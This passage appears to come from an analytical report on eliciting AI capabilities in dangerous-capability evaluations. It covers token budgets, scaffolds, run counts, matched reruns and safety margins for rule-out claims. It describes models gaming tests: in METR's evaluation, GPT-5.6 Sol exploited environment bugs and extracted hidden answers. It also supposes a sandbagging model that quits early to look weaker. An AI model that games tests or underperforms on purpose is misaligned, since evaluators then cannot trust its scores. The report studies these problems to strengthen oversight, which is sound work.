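The slope is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. If a model solves 40% of tasks at half the cap and 43% at the cap, the slope is about 10. McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 as weak growth. On TerminalBench, all six of their models still had slopes above 1 at 10 million tokens. The same calculation works for experiment budgets. Between $50 and $200, Claude Opus 5.5 gained at a rate of about 10.6 points on FrontierML for each tenfold increase in spending.

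The slope is unreliable when there are few runs. A slope of 1 means the score rises by only 0.3 percentage points over the last doubling of the budget, or one extra success in about 330 runs. A suite of six research tasks with 30 runs each has only 180 runs, so a single late success would make the curve look as if it were still rising when it might otherwise look flat.

If there is no curve, a reader can look at how the runs ended instead. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) proposes treating a response that hits the token cap as neither right nor wrong, since nobody knows how it would have ended. Medical researchers do the same with patients who are still alive when a study closes. Suppose that 20 runs produce 3 successes, 5 finished failures and 12 runs that hit the cap. The usual score, which counts unfinished runs as failures, is 15%. If all 12 unfinished runs would eventually have succeeded,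 the score would have been 75%. The true score is probably nearer 15%, but the test doesn't establish where in that range it falls.

Few unfinished runs and a flat curve are reassuring but can mislead. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a cap on turns, a timeout or poor handling of long histories can flatten a curve before the model has reached its limit. An agent may also stop because it wrongly treats the task as complete. In the experiments for *When Agents Slow Down*, the researchers resumed the session whenever an agent quit early and let it continue to 100 million tokens.

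Extending the time limit is the best way to tell whether it caused a model's failures. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes tests that raised the time limits on Terminal-Bench tasks up to 32-fold. At the standard limit, OpenAI's models did much better in Codex than in a simpler scaffold called Terminus-2, but most of the gap disappeared with more time, so Terminus-2 had mainly been slower. For most combinations of model and scaffold, the longest limit nearly eliminated timeouts, so the failures that remained must have had other causes.

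### How large a budget is informative

AISI wants to define "minimum informative budgets" for its evaluations by checking whether a model's reach, the set of tasks it can solve, has stopped growing with more compute. Below the budget where reach levels off, a failure may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if the model solves it in at least two independent runs, which excludes most lucky successes.

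AISI hasn't yet said how flat the curve has to be. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) uses a more exact definition for mathematical reasoning. Its "minimum sufficient budget" is the smallest token budget at which a model reaches 95% of its uncapped accuracy and doesn't fall below that level at any larger budget. On two sets of routine problems, 256 tokens were enough, but no budget qualified on harder competition problems because accuracy never stabilized.

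Research tasks may be more like the competition problems. A developer also has to test beyond the minimum budget to confirm that it has reached that minimum, which is slow when each run takes days. Shorter runs can help a little. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. But they also found that new models solve new tasks that are hard to predict, and those successes matter most for a rule-out claim.

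Where no minimum exists, developers can still publish the curve and say how far up the curve their own researchers are likely to go. Noam Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* proposes updating companies' preparedness frameworks to account for realistic use with large amounts of compute.

### A system-card entry with and without its settings

The following entry is invented, but every field in it is something a developer could easily publish.

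| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Halve the training time of a small language model, which took a human expert 8 hours |
| Developer's rule | The ability is absent if the model succeeds less than half the time |
| Result | 1 success in 10 runs |
| Scaffold | The company's standard research scaffold |
| Token budget | 4 million per run |
| Hardware and time | One H100 for up to 24 hours, with each training run taking 30 minutes |
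| Success by tokens used | None by 2 million, 1 by 4 million |
| How the runs ended | 1 succeeded, 6 ran out of tokens after about 7 hours, 3 agents stopped by themselves |

The developer concludes that the model lacks the ability. This is fair for single attempts at these settings. With one success in ten runs, the true success rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence, which is still below the developer's 50% threshold. However, a researcher could run five copies of the model and time their scripts to find the best one. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) is 50%, so by that measure the model is already at the threshold.

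The token budget also looks too small. Even on the interpretation most favorable to the developer, an eight-hour task should need at least 4.3 million tokens, and the cap was 4 million. The one success shows that the task was possible within the cap, but six of the nine failures ran out of tokens. If all six had succeeded with more tokens, the success rate would have been 70%. At the cap, the success rate rises by 33 percentage points per tenfold increase in the token budget, though this estimate depends entirely on one run.

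The agents that ran out of tokens got through only about 14 training runs, while the GPU time limit allowed up to 48, so GPU time was not the problem. The reader can conclude that 10% is a lower bound, that the entry doesn't support the rule-out claim, and that the developer should repeat the test with many more tokens, but not that the model would pass.

If the developer leaves out the last two rows, the cap still looks tight for an eight-hour task, but the reader can't tell whether any run reached it. If all nine failed runs had stopped on their own after 1 million tokens, a higher cap alone might have changed nothing. The reader has a reason to ask for the logs, but no good evidence that the score is too low.

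If the entry also omits the token budget, most readers would think the test was stronger than it was, because a full day on an H100, with time for 48 training runs, seems generous for a task that took a human eight hours. Anthropic and OpenAI publish about this much detail on their AI R&D tests, except that they often leave out the time limit as well.

Without the number of runs, the reader knows only that the model scored 10%. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%, while 100 successes in 1,000 runs would lower that limit to about 12%. If the 10% is an average over ten tasks, the model may solve one task every time and the others never, so more attempts won't help. Or it may solve each task one time in ten, and five attempts at each would raise the average to 41%.

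Finally, the developer might write only that the model was below the threshold. The reader then knows only that the model failed in at least one setup, which would be true of almost any model.

### Weaknesses that no published setting reveals

Suppose the developer repeats the test with 40 million tokens and 100 runs. Every run fails, every agent stops by itself well before the cap, and the curve is flat. This entry would pass every check above, but the model could still have the ability.

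The scaffold may be bad in ways that published settings don't show. A report can name the scaffold and list its tools without revealing that the scaffold gives the model confusing error messages, or that nobody spent a few hours fixing it. AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft," and the craft is hard to record in a table of settings. For example, complete settings for Anthropic's standard kernel test would not have revealed that another scaffold could more than double the score.

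Software faults can also stop an agent from using its full stated budget. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares successive versions of AIDE, a research scaffold. With the starting version, 48 runs at a larger budget on one benchmark ended early because of errors involving the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The paper reports these errors, but a reader who saw only the budget would have assumed that the agents could spend all of it. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* cites such bugs as one reason success rates are not enough, since agent tests depend on many pieces of software that can go wrong.

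A model that is holding back could produce the same entry. In all 100 runs, it could try a few weak ideas, declare the task finished and stop with most of its tokens unused. The reader would see a large budget, many attempts and a flat curve, and would trust the low score more than if the test had been short.

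## When a later, higher score shows that the first test was weak

Even complete settings can't rule out a bad scaffold or a model that is holding back. The best evidence of either is a later test on which the same model scores higher. But the later tester may have used a different version of the model, scored the runs differently or picked a lucky run. The model may also have cheated or found the solutions online. Even if better elicitation raised the score, that method may not have existed when the developer ran its test.

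### One set of runs, three scores

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the scoring rule alone can change a result. METR used its software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

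| How METR counted the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model, scaffold and runs are the same. Suppose a developer had published 11.3 hours, and an outsider who didn't check for cheating then reported 270. Both testers would have elicited the model equally well, but the gap would look like severe under-elicitation.

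METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Scoring a cheating run as either a failure or a success means assuming whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several long tasks, which reveal the most about a capable model. The two higher figures also exceed 16 hours, and the tasks can't reliably measure results above that, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

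The 11.3-hour figure may itself be too low. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If clearer instructions led Sol to honestly solve some of the tasks it had cheated on, its score would rise because of better elicitation. An outsider could check this by changing the instructions, applying the same cheating rule to every run and counting the honest successes.

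For most models, cheating matters much less. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, a monitoring program flagged 27 of 385 runs, and reviewers confirmed cheating in 14 of them. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the time horizon only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. Testers should publish the score under both rules. If the two scores are close, cheating can't explain much of a gap.

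### Other explanations for a gap

Several other things can make a later score higher, and a tester can check for each:

- Model version. One name can cover several models. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, but people using them in Codex still got the July versions. Two testers could therefore both report a score for GPT-5.6 Sol without having tested the same model. The check is to run both versions at the same settings, which is possible only while the developer keeps the old one available.
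- Tasks. Benchmarks change too. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics questions, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains. In METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Testers should compare scores only on tasks that haven't changed.
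- Scoring. Two analysts can get different results from the same runs. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking account of humans' failed attempts at METR's tasks raised the models' time horizons by 28–47%. The solution is to score both sets of runs with the same program, so the developer has to keep its raw results.
- Noise and selection. Some of the gains METR first measured on the nanoGPT speedrun were noise. Outsiders who try many setups are especially likely to be misled. If ten scaffolds all have a true success rate of 20% and each gets 30 runs, the best of them will score about 31% on average. The tester should run the winning setup again from scratch, preferably on tasks that played no part in choosing it.
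- Leaked solutions. Training on a task or its later solutions, which METR (2026) warns can inflate a score, affects both scores equally if both testers use the same version of the model, but internet access may not. OpenAI's post-training test allows internet access, so an agent that repeats it a year later can read a year's worth of new solutions. The outsider can cut off the internet in both runs, or use a task based on work the model has never seen, as Owen and Bye did.
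- New methods. The outsider may have used a scaffold or training technique that nobody had at the time of the first test. Running the model with only the older tools shows how much of the gain depends on the newer ones.

### A matched rerun with numbers

A matched rerun can separate many of these causes, especially if the outsider first tries to reproduce the developer's score, then changes one setting at a time before combining the changes. Skipping the reproduction is risky even when the model and tasks are identical. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that machine configuration alone can change a coding agent's score by more than the few percentage points that often separate the top models.

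In an invented example, a developer tests a model on twelve research tasks, with ten runs of each, and 24 of the 120 runs succeed. The developer has said it will consider the ability absent if the success rate is below 40%. An outsider gets the same version of the model and decides in advance to test four setups, again with ten runs per task.

| Tester and setup | Successes in 120 runs | Success rate |
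|---|---|---|
| Developer, published result | 24 | 20% |
| Outsider, developer's settings | 36 | 30% |
| Outsider, larger token budget | 42 | 35% |
| Outsider, better scaffold | 48 | 40% |
| Outsider, larger budget and better scaffold | 66 | 55% |

The outsider's best result is 35 points above the developer's, but only part of that comes from the settings:

55 − 20 = (55 − 30) + (30 − 20).

The settings account for the 25 points in the first bracket. The other 10 points, in the second bracket, come from the outsider failing to replicate the developer's result while supposedly running the same test. The cause could be different machines, a prompt the developer didn't mention, or luck.

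A standard significance test shows how plausible luck is. For success rates p₁ and p₂ in n₁ and n₂ runs, with p the success rate in all the runs together,

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

If the true rates were equal, z would fall outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time. The effect of the settings gives z = 3.9, which would happen by chance about once in ten thousand times. The failure to replicate gives z = 1.8, so it could easily be luck. But that doesn't prove the replication worked, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 21 points. Each tester would need about 290 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 20% and 30%, so comparing their logs would be less work.

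Neither change alone has a statistically significant effect. The larger budget adds 5 points (z = 0.8) and the better scaffold adds 10 (z = 1.6), but together they add 25. Perhaps the agent could make good use of the extra tokens only with the better scaffold, although the 10 points beyond the sum of the separate gains could also be due to chance. An outsider who changed only one setting at a time would have found no clear evidence that the test was weak.

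The model's score of 55% is above the developer's 40% threshold, and so is the whole confidence interval (46% to 64%). Suppose a reviewer then finds that the agent cheated in 12 of the 66 successful runs, and in none of the successes at the other settings. The score falls to 45%, with an interval of 36% to 54%. The settings still have a significant effect of 15 points (z = 2.4), but the model is no longer clearly above the threshold. The outsider has shown that the developer under-elicited the model and that the developer's rule-out claim is unsafe, but has not established that the model has the ability.

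These results apply only to the twelve tasks. The outsider's part took 480 runs, which would be very expensive if each lasted a day. With 30 runs per setup, a difference of this kind would be uncertain by around 22 points either way, so only a large gap would be detectable. Graded scores can need fewer runs because they carry more information than a pass or a fail. A tester comparing training scripts can also reduce noise by using the same random seeds for both, as some of the agents in Prime Intellect's speedrun did.

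### When the tasks are private

Outsiders can't rerun a private test, but the same developer may have published enough about another test for them to rerun that one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes its post-training test unusually well. The agent tries to improve three small open models on four public benchmarks, and OpenAI gives the scoring formula and shows how performance changes with reasoning effort. Each of the twelve combinations gets five hours on one GPU, so one attempt at all of them would take 60 GPU-hours. The original benchmark allows ten hours, which is an obvious stronger setting to try. An outsider would still need OpenAI's scaffold and the number of attempts.

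If such a rerun showed that OpenAI had badly under-elicited the model, readers would have reason to doubt the company's private debugging test too, particularly if the same team had used a similar scaffold. The evidence would be indirect, because tasks differ in how much they benefit from better elicitation.

The developer could also give an evaluator its private tasks, the scoring program and the original logs, so that the evaluator could rerun the test whenever a better scaffold came out. FrontierMath is a partial precedent. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions, but doesn't have access to the solutions for a holdout set of 50. A holdout set of research tasks would help show whether a developer had trained its model on the other tasks.

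If some tasks are too sensitive to leave the company, the developer could run the model itself and send the results to an evaluator for grading. OpenAI did this with 16 FrontierMath runs of its ChatGPT Agent, which Epoch AI graded. This arrangement protects against generous scoring, but it protects against weak elicitation only if the evaluator also chooses some of the settings.

### When the outsider scores lower

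In a well-known 2025 dispute, the later score was the lower one. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested the released model the following April and got about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) cited the discrepancy as a reason to scrutinize AI benchmarks closely. But OpenAI had not hidden the test conditions. According to Dataconomy, its research chief, Mark Chen, had said that the high score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings," and OpenAI's published results included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's.

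Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have had a better scaffold, used more compute, or tested on different problems (an earlier set of 180 instead of 290). The choice of problems probably doesn't explain the difference in scores by itself. If the 290 problems included all of the earlier 180, a model that solved 45 of the 180 would score at least 15.5% on the larger set.

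The model had also changed. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize, which runs a series of reasoning tests, that the released o3 was not the model it had previewed in December. The preview had scored 76% on ARC Prize's first test, and 88% when the testers lifted the limits on compute. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released version did significantly worse. Epoch AI would have needed both the preview model and OpenAI's scaffold to separate the causes of the FrontierMath gap.

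A similar gap for the smaller o3-mini points more toward elicitation as the cause. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's score of over 32%, which the model got with a Python tool, with the 11% that Epoch AI got using its own scaffold. Both tests ran the model at high reasoning effort, but they again used different sets of problems.

If anything, Epoch AI's outside tests were too weak, and none of this suggests that OpenAI's were. In November 2025 Epoch AI increased its token budget tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens. Technical faults also lowered some of its scores. In its test of xAI's Grok 4 on FrontierMath's 48 hardest private problems, the model solved one (2%), but 8 attempts failed because of errors in the connection to the model, and Epoch AI generally had to mark such attempts wrong.

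Using the developer's own scaffold doesn't always help. In METR's preliminary tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of under an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's. At METR's request, OpenAI confirmed that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, but METR didn't verify this. Without some assurance of this kind, a low score from an outside evaluator adds little support to a developer's rule-out claim.

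OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 raised a smaller question about which of its published scores an outsider should use for comparison. Fortune (2026) found that Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in a draft of the announcement and 99.99% in the live version. OpenAI said that such adjustments were normal, and that ARC Prize had independently measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful setup. The outside result supports the higher figure, but only for that setup. OpenAI also changed the scores it listed for other models. Claude Fable 5.1's score went from 87.8% to 78% in about three hours and was 83% the next day. An outsider who measured 88% for that model could have matched OpenAI's figure or beaten it by ten points, depending on when they looked.

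### A weak test or a later method

A matched rerun can show that better elicitation raises the score, but not whether the developer should have found the higher score itself. The first test was weak by the standards of its day if the developer's own researchers could have reached that score at the time with realistic effort. If the necessary methods came later, the test may have been good.

Anthropic's kernel task would have been a weak test if the company had reported only the score from its standard scaffold, because it already had a better, experimental one. But a developer that tested its model before TTT-Discover was invented could hardly have been expected to use that technique, which trains a model while it works on a problem.

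To tell the two apart, the outsider needs to know when each improvement became available. In the invented example above, suppose the larger token budget was possible from the start but the better scaffold came out six months later. The budget alone raised the success rate from 30% to 35%, which could be chance, and the large gain came only with the new scaffold, so there is little evidence that the original test was weak. But if the developer had been using a similar scaffold internally all along, leaving it out of the original test would have been a serious failure. Outsiders can date only public tools, so someone with access to the company's records has to check whether the developer had one.

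A developer whose test was weak should improve its testing and recheck other low scores from the same setup. If a new method unlocked the ability instead, the developer did nothing wrong, but it should retest every model still in use that it had judged to lack the ability.

### The margin a rule-out claim needs

Later elicitation methods matter because a rule-out claim has to hold for as long as people use the model, which can be years if anyone downloads its open weights or steals private ones.

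Requiring g × s to be below the threshold T, where s is the measured score and g the most that today's best elicitation could multiply it by, doesn't allow for this. If new methods could multiply the result by up to m before the next test, the claim is safe only if

s × g × m < T.

On Anthropic's kernel task, a model would ordinarily need to score below about 44×. If the company thought new methods might double the result within six months, the limit would fall to about 22×.

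Nobody can know m in advance, but past progress gives some idea of its size. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR similarly projected how far OpenAI's models might progress in six months, starting from the measured time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. The 97.5th percentile of the projection was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought that most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and that agents at that level were still unlikely to speed up AI R&D more than tenfold. The 20-hour limit is about 7.4 times the measured value. A single model would probably need a smaller margin, since the projection includes gains from training new models. However, METR excluded major breakthroughs, and a new elicitation method could be a breakthrough for an old model.

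Much of a margin like this can disappear quickly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours. That is about four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out about three months before Opus 4.6.

Applying the same 7.4-fold margin to Sol's 11.3 hours gives about 84 hours, far beyond the 16 hours that METR's tasks can reliably measure. A developer with a model at that level needs harder tasks before it can use a time horizon to rule anything out. A smaller margin can also be enough if the developer limits its claim to a few months and repeats the test as soon as its researchers adopt a better scaffold.
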